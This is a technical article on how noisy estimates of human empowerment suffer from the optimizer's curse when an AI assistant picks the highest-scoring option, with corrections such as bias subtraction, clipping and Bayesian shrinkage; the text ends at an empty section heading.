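# Pessimistic and uncertainty-penalized selection on noisy estimates of human empowerment

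## What the assistant estimates, and why the top estimate is too high

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much control an agent's actions give it over what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a general-purpose drive for artificial agents, so that a robot with no task could still behave sensibly by moving toward states where its actions made a large difference. Later researchers applied the measure to people. An AI assistant that does not know what a person wants can try to leave that person with as much control as possible, and so be of some use whatever the person's goal is.

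The assistant can't measure a person's empowerment directly, so it estimates it using a model of how the world responds to the person, and the model contains errors. If the assistant always takes the option with the highest estimate, it will tend to choose one it has overestimated, leaving the person with less control than expected. Decision analysts call this tendency the optimizer's curse. Proposed corrections include pulling estimates toward a prior expectation, subtracting a penalty for uncertainty, and choosing at random with odds that favour high estimates. Any of these can also do harm by causing the assistant to pass over an option that really was the best.

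### Empowerment in bits

A channel, in information theory, is anything that turns inputs into outputs with some degree of reliability. Its capacity is the largest amount of information that the output can carry about the input when the sender is free to use the inputs in any proportions. For empowerment, the inputs are the person's possible actions and the outputs are later states of the world:

empowerment in state s = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

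Here A is the action (or a sequence of actions), S′ is the later state, and I is mutual information, which measures how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other on average. The maximum is over all probability distributions p(a) on the possible values of A.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, give the simplest case, an agent on a grid that can move up, down, left or right, with each move reliably leading to a different square. The four distinguishable outcomes give a capacity of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A person in a hallway with four working doors to different rooms also has a capacity of 2 bits. If two of the doors open onto the same room, capacity falls to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If all four rooms differ but the person ends up in the wrong one a tenth of the time, with the three wrong rooms equally likely,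 this unreliability lowers capacity from 2 bits to 1.37.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin, Kiciman and colleagues, 2020) applied this definition to assistance, with the human's actions as the input to the channel. Empowerment depends on what a person could do, so someone who always takes the leftmost door still has 2 bits of empowerment in that hallway.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis, Levine and colleagues, 2024) uses a different quantity, effective empowerment, which is the information that a person's actions carry about future states under the way the person actually behaves. The person who always takes the leftmost door scores zero. A person who uses two of the doors equally often, and never the others, scores 1 bit. The change is partly practical, since an assistant can collect data on how people actually behave but has none on people acting to maximize a channel's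 capacity.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) starts from goals instead. For each goal a person might have, the assistant estimates the discounted probability that the person would reach it, raises that number to a power, and adds up the results. The logarithm of the sum is again in bits, so a person who can reach any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits.

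These scores can disagree badly even without estimation error. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, construct a case in which a person has four possible goals and three time steps. Under the first policy, the assistant blocks every goal but at each step lets the person flip one of seven switches, or none. The switches have no bearing on any of the goals, but they give each step eight distinguishable outcomes, which makes 3 bits per step and 9 bits in total. Under the second policy, the switches don't work and the person can reach any of the four goals with certainty, but the channel capacity is only 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximizes channel capacity therefore chooses the first policy, and correcting for noise would not change that choice because these values contain no noise.

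### Taking the highest score

The assistant chooses its next action by greedy selection. It lists the things it could do (fetch a key, unlock a door, step out of the way), predicts the state that would follow each, estimates the person's empowerment in that state, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

In practice, the comparison between estimates may be less visible. Myers and colleagues use their estimate as the reward in reinforcement learning, so the assistant's policy shifts toward highly scored actions gradually during training, not at a single moment of choice. The assistant still favors high estimates, and does so in every situation it meets.

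Heitzig and Potham's assistant chooses actions at random, with probabilities that rise with the estimated long-term power of the humans. A parameter sets how steeply they rise, and if it were infinite, the assistant would always take an action with the highest estimate. One reason they give for keeping it finite is that some actions only seem empowering, because the model is wrong or the metric misses an important aspect of power.

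### The optimizer's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler named the effect in a 2006 paper on decision analysis, and Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reprints their examples. In one example, an analyst separately estimates the values of three options, all of which have a true value of zero. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors for each option average out to zero, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one. The analyst then picks the option with the highest estimate.

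The winning estimate is at or below zero only if all three estimates are, which has a one in eight chance. The winning estimate is therefore too high seven times in eight. Since the true value of whatever the analyst picked is still zero, the average overestimate is 0.85 standard deviations.

The average overestimate grows with the number of options, but at a slowing rate. It is 0.56 standard deviations for two equal options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. For thirty, it is around 2, according to a passage from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* quoted in the LessWrong post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. If an assistant compares thirty equally good states and its empowerment estimates have a standard deviation of half a bit, it will overstate the winner's empowerment by about one bit on average, the difference between two working doors and four.

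The overestimate is largest when the options' true values are equal. It shrinks when one option is much better than the rest, because that option usually has the top estimate despite the noise. The 2006 paper calculated how fast the overestimate shrinks for three options with evenly spaced true values, but the numbers were wrong. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced the mistake to their simulation model and supplied new figures. Some of these follow, with all quantities in standard deviations of the noise.

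| Spacing between true values | Overestimate as published in 2006 | Corrected overestimate | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

When the true values are 1.0 apart, the expected overestimate is 0.54, about two and a half times the published figure of 0.22. Ben-Haim's notes, written twelve years after the correction, still reproduce the wrong figures.

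It may seem odd that unbiased estimates do not prevent any of this. Ben-Haim gives a short proof. Call the option with the highest estimate the winner, and the option with the highest true value the best. Then:

(winner's estimate − winner's true value) ≥ (winner's estimate − best's true value) ≥ (best's estimate − best's true value)

The first step holds because no option has a higher true value than the best one. The second holds because no option has a higher estimate than the winner. Over many repetitions, the last term averages to zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the first term averages to zero or more. The first term's average is strictly positive whenever another option sometimes has a higher estimate than the best one. Unbiased estimates have errors that average to zero for any option named in advance, but not necessarily for the winner, because the errors help determine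 which option wins.

### Three yardsticks

An option can be a good choice even if its estimated value is too high. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, makes this point about decision trees, where choosing the branch with the higher expected payoff may be sensible but believing the resulting total is a mistake.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, express this algebraically for firms that run randomized tests and deploy the best-performing version. They compare the winner's estimate with the winner's own true value and with the true value of the best option. The first gap is the selection overestimate. Subtracting the second gap from the first gives regret, the true value lost by not picking the best option.

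In Smith and Winkler's row for a spacing of 1.0, the middle option is selected about 22% of the time, which loses 1 in true value relative to the best option, and the lowest is selected about 5% of the time, which loses 2. The average regret is therefore about 0.32. Subtracting that from the corrected overestimate of 0.54 leaves 0.22, the figure published in 2006. The original simulation seems to have compared the winning estimate with the best option's true value instead of the selected option's true value.

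Regret also doesn't rise and fall with the overestimate, so an assistant can greatly overestimate the option it picks and still choose as well as possible. When all three options are equal, the overestimate is at its largest, but regret is zero because every choice is equally good. At a spacing of 1.0, regret has risen to 0.32 while the overestimate has fallen.

The remaining measure is usefulness cost, which is the true empowerment, or task success, that a person loses because a correction changed the assistant's choice. It compares the corrected assistant with the same assistant without the correction, whereas regret compares the assistant with an ideal that nobody can identify in advance. Measured in empowerment, usefulness cost equals regret with the correction minus regret without it, so it is negative when the correction improves the choice. Task success must be measured separately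 because, as the switchboard example shows, empowerment and help don't always go together.

A correction can improve one of these without improving another. Subtracting 0.85 from each estimate in the three-option example removes the average overestimate, but the ranking stays the same, so the assistant makes the same choice as before. Any adjustment that preserves the order of the estimates also leaves the choice unchanged. An assistant that never acts would have no overestimate, because it knows precisely how much control the person has now, but it would give no help.

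Corrections begin to affect the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins. The first is labeled 50, which is exact. Each of the other nine holds 45 coins, but its label is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and these labels run from 36 to 60. Greedy selection takes the box marked 60, which gives an overestimate of 15 coins and a regret of 5. A rule that penalizes noisy labels takes the first box, which removes both the overestimate and the regret. It gains 5 coins over greedy selection, so its usefulness cost is minus 5. This result depends on the contents the commenter chose. If the box marked 60 had held 58 coins, the cautious rule's usefulness cost would have been 8.

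Simulations by Berman and colleagues support the distinction between reporting a value and choosing an option. With two treatments, choosing by the uncorrected estimates gave the lowest regret at every effect size where the choice mattered. When the treatments were similar, the least biased estimate of the winner's value came from cross-fitting, which uses one part of the data to pick the winner and another to value it. When the treatments differed greatly, the uncorrected estimate had both the lowest regret and the least bias. The treatments had equal noise, which favours choosing by the uncorrected estimates. An assistant that compares familiar states with ones it has hardly seen faces unequal noise, so its situation is closer to the boxes example.

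### Where the error comes from

Suppose the assistant estimates 1.37 bits for the hallway. If it has watched thousands of attempts and the doors really do lead people to the wrong place a tenth of the time, then 1.37 is correct and more data won't raise it. But if it has watched only ten attempts, one of which went wrong, the true figure could be 2 bits or well under 1.

Only uncertainty from the assistant's own lack of knowledge produces the curse. Chance in the world already lowers true empowerment through the definition of channel capacity, so penalizing it again would count the same unreliability twice. It is hard for an agent to tell the two apart using only its model. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that avoids a noisy region because it predicts little control there. The agent is right if the region really is noisy, but it would make the same prediction if it had merely failed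 to explore the region, in which case it should explore. Ignorance can therefore lower an empowerment estimate as well as raise it, and a rule that treats every unpredictable state as dangerous will leave some good options permanently untried.

The winner's overestimate also depends on whether errors are independent across options. In Smith and Winkler's example, two options are equally good, and each is equally likely to be estimated too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the winner is overestimated by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors always agree, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the winner's average error is zero. For normally distributed errors with a common correlation ρ, the overestimate among equal options is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a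 correlation of 0.5 reduces the 0.85 for three options to 0.60.

An error that adds the same amount to every option does not affect which one is chosen. Myers and colleagues' estimator has this kind of error, because it recovers effective empowerment only up to an unknown additive constant. They note that the constant does not change which policy is best. It would, however, make any reported number of bits unreliable.

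Shared error is more dangerous when it grows with some feature of the options. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate world models and so lead to "wishful thinking", especially about human behaviour. For example, an assistant whose model exaggerates how well people cope with long menus will overrate long menus, the longest ones most, and so will keep choosing them. Averaging repeated estimates does not remove this error, and neither does comparing several models if they all learned it from the same data. Corrections for the optimizer's curse assume that the assistant can roughly gauge an estimate's uncertainty, which it cannot do here.

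### Whether empowerment already answers the curse

In a LessWrong comment thread, one participant argued that empowerment is itself the right response to uncertain value estimates. In the commenter's example, an agent can make a move that keeps ten later options open or a move that keeps only one of those ten, which by luck has the highest estimate. A planner that values each move by the best option it leads to will rate the two moves equally. The commenter thinks this is clearly wrong. Estimates of distant outcomes are poor, but they improve as the outcomes draw near, so an agent with ten options left can choose among them later with better information. The commenter argues that a planner using a soft maximum instead of the maximum would prefer the first move. Carried far enough, on this argument, the correction becomes a preference for keeping options open, which is a preference for empowerment.

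This is partly right. Suppose the true values of the ten options vary independently with a standard deviation of one, and the agent will learn them exactly before it has to choose. Holding all ten is then worth 1.54 more, on average, than holding one picked blindly. This is the same number as in the optimizer's curse, but here it is a real gain. If no new information will arrive, however, the agent will pick the same option after either move, so there is no gain, and the planner that rated the moves equally was right.

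The soft maximum does not reflect this difference. The form that suits the argument is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which adds a bonus for the number of options whether or not the agent will learn anything. Ten equal estimates get a bonus of log₂ 10, or 3.32, which equals the empowerment of someone with ten reliable outcomes. (An average weighted toward the higher estimates, also called softmax, would favour the second move, because averaging the top estimate with nine lower ones gives a result below the top estimate.) Noisy inputs also bias the logarithmic form upward, as they do the ordinary maximum, because both functions are convex.

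The larger difficulty for an assistant is that it must estimate empowerment too. When it judges that a person has ten options open, it is making a prediction, which can be wrong like any other. If it ranks ten equally empowering states and each estimate has half a bit of noise, the top estimate will be too high by 0.77 bits on average, just as it would be if the assistant were estimating value.

In another exchange in the thread, a critic pointed out that a fence at the top of a staircase takes an option away from a child but is still a good idea. The commenter replied that a fall would reduce the child's control far more than the fence does, and that the assistant should calculate empowerment with its own superior model of the world rather than the child's. That answer is reasonable for the fence, but it makes the result depend entirely on the assistant's model. If the model includes an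 option that the person does not really have, that option raises the score as much as a real one.

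## Measured errors in empowerment estimates

The size and direction of the error in an empowerment estimate depend on how the assistant makes the estimate. It can count what followed each action in the past, train a model to guess from a later state which action the person took, or train a model to distinguish the state that actually followed from decoys. Counting overestimates empowerment on average, most of all where the world is unpredictable. The trained models can err in either direction.

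### Counting what followed each action

An assistant can estimate empowerment by recording how often each action led to each outcome, treating those frequencies as the true probabilities, and computing the mutual information from them. This is called the plug-in estimate, and it tends to be too high because chance makes actions look more different than they are. Suppose a person has five buttons, and a light comes on half the time whichever one they press. After a few presses of each, the light will have come on more often for some buttons than for others, and that difference raises the estimate even though the person has no control over the light.

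Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the size of this error for large samples. With r actions, s outcomes and n samples, the plug-in estimate is too high on average by

(r − 1)(s − 1) / 2n nats

where one nat is 1.44 bits. The derivation writes mutual information as the entropy of the actions, plus the entropy of the outcomes, minus the entropy of the action–outcome pairs. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread. A finite sample tends to look less even than its source, so each plug-in entropy comes out too low, by the number of categories minus one, divided by 2n. There are many more pairs than actions or outcomes, so the entropy with the minus sign falls furthest short, and the total is too high.

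With five actions, 20 outcomes and 100 samples, the bias is 4 × 19 / 200 = 0.38 nats, or 0.55 bits. With four outcomes instead of 20, it is 0.06 nats, or 0.09 bits. If a person has no control in either of two places, an assistant that estimates empowerment by counting outcomes will therefore nearly always prefer the place with more possible outcomes. Steck (2012), in *Ranking by Dependence*, describes the same bias in machine learning, where ranking variables by uncorrected mutual information favours those with many possible values. *Inhibition does not affect the timing code for vocalizations*, a study of hearing in mice, found that the estimated information rose with the number of response classes even for random artificial responses, which carried no information.

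Bâ's formula assumes that every action can lead to every outcome. Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015), in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, give a more general version for neuroscience, where the inputs are stimuli and the outputs are nerve responses. Translated to actions, the bias is

[ Σ (Rₐ − 1) − (R − 1) ] / 2n nats

where Rₐ is the number of outcomes that action a can produce, R is the number that any action can produce, and the sum runs over the actions. When each action has only one possible outcome, the sum is zero and the upward bias disappears. (The small negative remainder arises because a random sample of actions is itself uneven.) In a hallway with four reliable doors, an assistant that has seen someone use each door once already has the right answer, 2 bits.

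If five actions all lead at random to any of 20 outcomes, the true empowerment is zero. But an assistant that sees each action once has a 58% chance of seeing five different outcomes, and it will then estimate log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, the most that five actions can give. So counting favours chaotic places over orderly ones, most strongly where the assistant has the least experience.

Bâ tried to correct the bias by subtracting it in simulations of an insurance portfolio with three age groups and four levels of claim. The true mutual information was 0.0097 nats. With 100 samples, the plug-in estimate was too high by about 0.03 nats, an error three times the true value. Subtracting the bias centred the estimates near the true value. The correction helped most with 200 samples or fewer and made little difference beyond 500.

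Both formulas assume enough samples for every possible action–outcome pair to turn up many times. The example with 20 outcomes has 100 samples for 100 pairs, an average of one per pair. If the actions don't affect the outcome and all outcomes are equally likely, the exact average error is 0.45 nats, so subtracting 0.38 leaves 0.07. This correction also requires the assistant to know that 20 outcomes are possible. If it counts only the outcomes it has seen, it will find about 13 for each action and subtract only about 0.20 nats, less than half the error. In simulations by Ince and colleagues with 256 possible responses, the bias became negligible only at 32 samples per response for each stimulus. At that rate, an assistant facing 20 outcomes would have to watch a person try each action 640 times.

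Even after a perfect correction for bias, some estimates are noisier than others. When actions have no effect, Steck gives the standard deviation of the plug-in estimate as √d / (√2 n) nats, where d is (r − 1)(s − 1). This is 0.062 nats for the place with 20 outcomes and 0.024 nats for the place with four. After the subtraction both estimates average about zero, but the one with 20 outcomes is two and a half times as noisy. Among many places where actions have no effect, the highest estimates will therefore still come mostly from those with many outcomes.

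Estimating empowerment itself adds a further bias, because empowerment is a maximum over all the ways the person could distribute their actions. The maximization gives extra weight to the actions that look most distinctive, including those that look distinctive only by luck. Suppose the person has pressed each of the five dead buttons twice. If the assistant assumes that the person uses the buttons equally often, its estimate averages 0.42 bits. If it looks for the best mix of buttons, the average rises to 0.69 bits. In more than half of cases, the light will have come on after both presses of one button and after neither press of another, and the assistant will conclude that the person has complete control of the light.

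If the number of tries per action is fixed in advance, the estimate can't be too low on average. Channel capacity is a convex function of the outcome probabilities, and the observed frequencies equal those probabilities on average. By Jensen's inequality, the average capacity computed from the frequencies is therefore at least the true capacity. Effective empowerment does not maximize over actions, so it avoids this part of the error but not the rest.

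### Guessing the action from its result

Counting also becomes impossible when outcomes are camera images or pages of text, which rarely repeat exactly. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a decoder, a neural network that takes the first and last states and gives a probability for each sequence of actions that might have connected them. Their method uses the inequality

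I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + average of log q(A | S′, s)

where H is the entropy of the actions and q is the probability that the decoder gives to the actions really taken. The two sides are equal when the decoder's probabilities are the true ones. Otherwise the right-hand side is lower, which makes it a variational lower bound.

In the hallway with four reliable doors, a person who uses them equally often has an action entropy of 2 bits. A decoder that always gives the right door a probability of 1 yields an estimate of 2 bits. A half-trained decoder that gives the right door a probability of 0.7 lowers the estimate to 2 + log₂ 0.7 = 1.49 bits, and one that gives all four doors equal probability lowers it to zero. A decoder that gives a wrong door high probability can make the estimate negative. The estimate may therefore be too low for a state that the assistant has hardly seen.

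*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) treats this as a drawback, warning that lower-bound estimators can understate a dependence when the model is poor. It prefers plug-in estimates because they are biased upward, which makes sense there because the aim is to keep a dependence small. But upward bias is more dangerous than downward bias for an assistant that picks the highest estimate.

However, the inequality holds only on average over the true distribution of outcomes, and a decoder's score on its own training data can be far above the true value. Suppose each press of a dead button produces a slightly different camera image. A large enough network can memorize which button went with which image and name the right button every time on those images. With five equally used buttons, the estimate then reaches 2.32 bits. When outcomes are few enough to count, the best training score an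 unrestricted decoder can achieve equals the plug-in estimate, so it has the bias described above.

Scoring the decoder on fresh data prevents this. *Mutual Information Estimation via Triangular Transport Maps* (2026) separates the two remaining errors for a related estimator. One comes from the limited number of evaluation samples and shrinks with more samples, while the other comes from the fitted model and shrinks only with more or better training. On fresh data, a decoder's average score cannot exceed the true mutual information, but individual scores vary around that average, so the highest-scoring of many states can still have a score that is too high. Theorems on confidence bounds also give precise limits on how large a lower bound a finite sample can guarantee.

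To avoid evaluating every action sequence, Mohamed and Rezende trained another network to output a state's empowerment directly, by minimizing squared error. They used its output, rather than the bound, as their final estimate. The network can overestimate or underestimate, so this estimate is no longer a lower bound.

They checked it in small rooms with at most 400 states, where an agent with five actions planned five steps ahead from images of 20 × 20 pixels. The exact values came from the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which finds a channel's capacity by repeatedly adjusting the action probabilities. Exact and estimated empowerment peaked in the same places, such as the centre of a large room. In a pair of connected rooms, the correlation between exact and estimated values was 1.00 and R² was 0.90. Because the correlation was so high, the lower R² suggests that the estimates were shifted or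 stretched, which would not change the choice of state. But nothing else moved in these rooms, and empowerment is easier to estimate in predictable places.

Other work has used such estimates without checking them this way. Kumar (2018), in *Empowerment-driven Exploration using Mutual Information Estimation*, used a different neural lower bound as an agent's reward in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare. The agent learned to leave the first room and collect rewards, while an agent trained only on the game's points collected none. The signal therefore encouraged useful exploration, but an inaccurate estimate could have done that too.

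### Subtracting two contrastive scores

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* calls its method Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR). ESR pairs a moment from recorded play with the state that occurred a random number of steps later. It mixes this state with later states from other moments, called negatives, and trains a network with the InfoNCE objective to score the true state highest. After enough training, the score approximates the logarithm of how much more likely the later state is, given the network's information about the earlier moment, than it is in general.

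ESR learns two such scores. For one, the network sees the current state, the assistant's action and the human's action. For the other, it sees the same things without the human's action. Subtracting the second score from the first cancels the later state's general frequency and leaves

log [ P(later state | state, both actions) / P(later state | state, assistant's action) ] + constant

Averaged over what happens, this is the human's effective empowerment plus a constant, and it serves as the assistant's reward.

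Myers and colleagues tested the method by measuring how well the assistant helped simulated humans. In a gridworld, the human tried to reach a goal while the assistant moved blocks. They compared ESR with *AvE*, which scores a state by how widely random rollouts from it spread. With two blocks, ESR learned more slowly than *AvE* but eventually did about as well. In the harder versions, with up to ten blocks, ESR did much better, and *AvE* did worse than an assistant acting at random. The second test used Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare dishes together. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens, including for an assistant that tries to infer the human's reward.

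| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | *AvE* | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

ESR came first in all three. The random assistant did surprisingly well, beating *AvE* every time. These results measure how much the assistants helped, which is what matters in the end, but they don't show how accurate the estimates were, because the experiments did not compare them with exact empowerment.

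Later work gives reason to question the paper's argument that the leftover constant is harmless. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, use nearly the same subtraction in EELMA, a method for measuring how much control AI agents have in text environments. They write the leftover terms as C₁(o, a) and C₂(o), where o is the observation and a is the action, and say that these terms need not cancel when the number of negatives is finite or training is imperfect. A leftover term that varies between states can change which state ranks highest.

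The disagreement comes partly from a difference in training. EELMA trains the network only to match a moment to its later state. This task compares candidates only for the same moment, so adding five points to every score for one moment changes nothing. Scores can therefore be too high for some moments and too low for others. ESR also trains the network to match a later state to its moment. This task compares scores across moments, so such offsets would cause mistakes, and training removes them. With perfect training on both tasks, scores can be off only by a single constant shared by all moments, so the claim in the ESR paper is correct. It does not extend to EELMA. EELMA's objective does not penalize the offsets however many negatives are used, although Song and colleagues expect their residuals to vanish as that number grows.

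Training is never perfect, so ESR's scores will also contain errors that vary by state. Even a constant error is harmless only if the assistant's behaviour does not affect how long an episode lasts. If the episode ends when the human reaches the goal, a positive constant error at every step rewards the assistant for delaying the human.

InfoNCE gives a lower bound on the information in each network's inputs, but subtracting one lower bound from another can give an estimate that is too high. Suppose the state and the human's action together carry 3 bits about the later state, and the state alone carries 2, so the action contributes 1. Bounds of 2.9 and 1.5 are both valid, but their difference is 1.4. *Mutual Information Estimation via Triangular Transport Maps* proves that, for estimators that fit one model with an input and one without it, the bias equals the error of the model without the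 input minus the error of the model with it. Improving only the model that includes the action can therefore turn an underestimate into an overestimate.

### EELMA compared with counted values

EELMA's accuracy has been tested more directly than ESR's. Song and colleagues had language models play two text games, a 5 × 5 gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi with four disks, which has 81 configurations. In the gridworld's three versions, the agent was shut in by fixed boxes, had an open route between them, or was surrounded by boxes it could move. The researchers used EELMA to estimate the agent's effective empowerment in each state from 800 recorded games, then compared the estimates with "ground truth" values. The rank correlation was between 0.80 and 0.94.

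The ground truth was itself a plug-in estimate, computed from counts in recorded games, so it has the upward bias described earlier. If both sets of estimates used the same games, as the paper's description suggests, chance patterns in those games would raise both, and the correlation would overstate EELMA's accuracy.

A high correlation across all states is also weak evidence that the estimate is accurate for the state an assistant would select. Suppose 81 states have normally distributed true values, and the estimates have independent normal errors with mean zero. If the correlation between estimates and true values is 0.9, the top estimate is too high by about 0.51 standard deviations of the true values on average. If the correlation is 0.8, it is too high by about 1.09. A better test would re-estimate the states with the highest estimates, using new games.

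Song and colleagues compare agents by average empowerment over many states, which works if the residuals average out to roughly zero. The requirement is stricter for an assistant choosing between two states, because it needs the residuals in those two states to be equal.

Some of the paper's other results indicate how large the errors are. In a test on shopping websites, some agents had to find and enter a password. The estimates averaged 0.268 bits for valid login entries and −0.094 bits for invalid ones. True empowerment is never negative, so the average for invalid entries was too low by at least 0.094 bits. Retraining the networks with different random seeds gave estimates between 0.37 and 0.47 bits for one web-browsing agent. Penalties for ensemble disagreement use this kind of variation.

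Paraphrasing caused larger problems for counting. When a language model reworded the state descriptions, so that the same state could appear in many forms, average empowerment by counting in the gridworld fell from 0.134 bits to 0.011. The rewording varied the starting states as well as the outcomes. More varied outcomes usually raise a plug-in estimate, but if every description looks like a new state, the assistant has seen only one action in each, and a single action carries no information. EELMA's average rose only slightly, from 0.149 to 0.155.

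The results for the Tower of Hanoi conflict. In the main text, EELMA's root-mean-square error is 0.127 bits after paraphrasing, down from 0.158 before. In an appendix, its average estimate falls from 0.223 bits to 0.025, against a counted average of 0.295. If both results cover the same states, the error after paraphrasing must be at least 0.27 bits, because a root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the difference between the averages. The appendix also describes the loss of accuracy as substantial, so the claim of robustness is well supported only for the gridworld.

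The researchers also asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to estimate empowerment from a definition and statistics on each state, including the number of different actions and next states seen. Its scores were 10 to 25 times too high, which the paper attributes to the model confusing varied outcomes with control. But the prompt asked for scores from 0 to 10, with 5 or 6 meaning moderate influence, while the true averages were a fraction of a bit, so much of the gap may come from the scale. The gap also doesn't show whether the model ranked the states correctly, which matters more for an assistant.

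Varied outcomes can also mislead a good estimator. In simulated customer service for a shop, where every agent failed nearly all its tasks, EELMA scored smaller models higher than larger ones. The smaller models made many different invalid requests to the software and got back many different error messages. A more accurate estimate would not have helped, because their actions did carry information about what happened next, as did the useless switches in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' constructed case.

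### Clipping at the ceiling

Some overestimates are easy to recognize. An outcome can't carry more information about an action than the choice of action contains, so one-step empowerment is at most the logarithm of the number of actions. With five actions, the maximum is 2.32 bits. Replacing an estimate of 2.9 bits with 2.32 therefore brings it closer to the true value.

Clipping also doesn't make the assistant less useful if all the options have the same ceiling and it breaks ties by the original estimates, because it makes the same choice as before and reports a more accurate number. When the ceilings differ, clipping can change the choice. Suppose a state with two actions has an estimate of 1.6 bits and a state with four actions has an estimate of 1.4 bits. Clipping lowers the first estimate to its ceiling of 1 bit, so the assistant picks the second state. That will often be an improvement,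 but it is a worse choice if the true values are 1 bit and 0.8 bits.

The number of possible outcomes also sets a ceiling, which is sometimes tighter. In the rooms used by Mohamed and Rezende, five steps with five actions allow 5 × 2.32 = 11.6 bits by the first rule, but an agent on an open floor can reach only 61 squares in five steps, which lowers the limit to 5.93 bits. For effective empowerment, the ceiling is the entropy of the person's actual behaviour. Empowerment also has a floor of zero, and checking estimates against it would have caught EELMA's negative ones.

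Plug-in estimates never exceed the ceiling, because they are what the true mutual information would be if the observed frequencies were exact. A decoder's bound can't exceed it either, since the logarithm of a probability is never positive. Clipping therefore matters only for estimates without such a limit, such as Mohamed and Rezende's final network and the contrastive differences. Even there, ESR's unknown constant makes clipping hard to apply, because a score of 2.9 might be a correct 1.9 plus an offset of 1. Clipping also misses most overestimates, because they lie below the ceiling. In EELMA's Tower of Hanoi, an agent chooses among six moves from one rod to another, which gives a ceiling of 2.58 bits. The average estimate was 0.22, so an estimate there could be ten times too high and clipping would not change it.

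## Shrinking estimates toward a prior: theory and field data

Clipping corrects only impossible estimates, but shrinkage also corrects unlikely ones. An estimate of 2 bits is less credible in a building where most rooms offer about 1 bit than in one where 2 bits is common, and less credible after ten observations than after ten thousand. Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian correction that accounts for both factors in their 2006 paper, *The optimizer's curse*.

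### The normal case

Suppose the options' true values vary normally around a mean m with variance t². This distribution is the prior. Each estimate V is the true value μ plus normal noise with mean zero and variance s². By Bayes' rule, the probability density of μ, once the assistant has seen V, is proportional to

exp(−(μ − m)² / 2t²) × exp(−(V − μ)² / 2s²)

The first factor falls as μ moves away from the prior mean, and the second falls as μ moves away from the estimate. Their product is another normal curve, so its mean lies at its peak, where (μ − m)/t² = (V − μ)/s². Solving for μ gives

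posterior mean = m + t²/(t² + s²) × (V − m)

The fraction is the weight on the estimate. Suppose empowerment across rooms has a mean of 1 bit and a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, an estimate of 2 bits gets a weight of 0.5 and shrinks to 1.5 bits. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 bit, the weight is 0.2 and the estimate shrinks to 1.2 bits.

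### Why the average overestimate disappears

If the prior and the noise model are right, an assistant that chooses and reports by posterior means has an expected selection overestimate of zero. The estimates determine which option it picks, and given those estimates, the option's average true value is by definition its posterior mean, which is the number the assistant reports. The gap between the reported and true values therefore averages zero for every possible set of estimates, and so it averages zero overall.

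Unbiased estimates lack this property, because their errors average zero for each true value, not for each set of estimates.

The option with the highest posterior mean also has the highest expected true value, given the estimates, so no other rule using the same estimates does better on average than choosing it. Shrinkage therefore either raises average usefulness or leaves it unchanged, though individual choices can still turn out worse.

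The average is over many sets of options whose true values follow the prior. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) explain the limits of this in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, using product tests at Meta. If a company tests many different changes and launches the successful ones, a good prior is enough. If it tests one change many times and estimates the effect from only the successful tests, it needs a further correction. An assistant would have the same problem if it re-estimated the same room every day and kept only the high estimates.

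The posterior mean must also account for everything that influenced the choice. Mudd and colleagues simulated launches that required good results on two related measures, but analyzed only one of them. Ordinary shrinkage lowered the estimates too much because it ignored the second good result. An assistant that chooses by empowerment plus progress on a task could make the same error.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) identifies where the proof fails. The analyst averages over true values using a chosen prior, but the world produces true values by its own process, and the errors cancel only if the two match. The post expects most people's priors to be too wide, since a wide prior expresses ignorance, and some overestimate then remains. With equal noise and the right prior mean, the remaining overestimate is

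(weight used − correct weight) × (average winning estimate − m)

If the prior is too narrow, the assistant underestimates the option it selects. Underestimating the noise has the same effect as widening the prior. The proof also fails if the noise does not average zero, as with count-based estimates, unless the assistant first subtracts that bias.

### When shrinkage changes the choice

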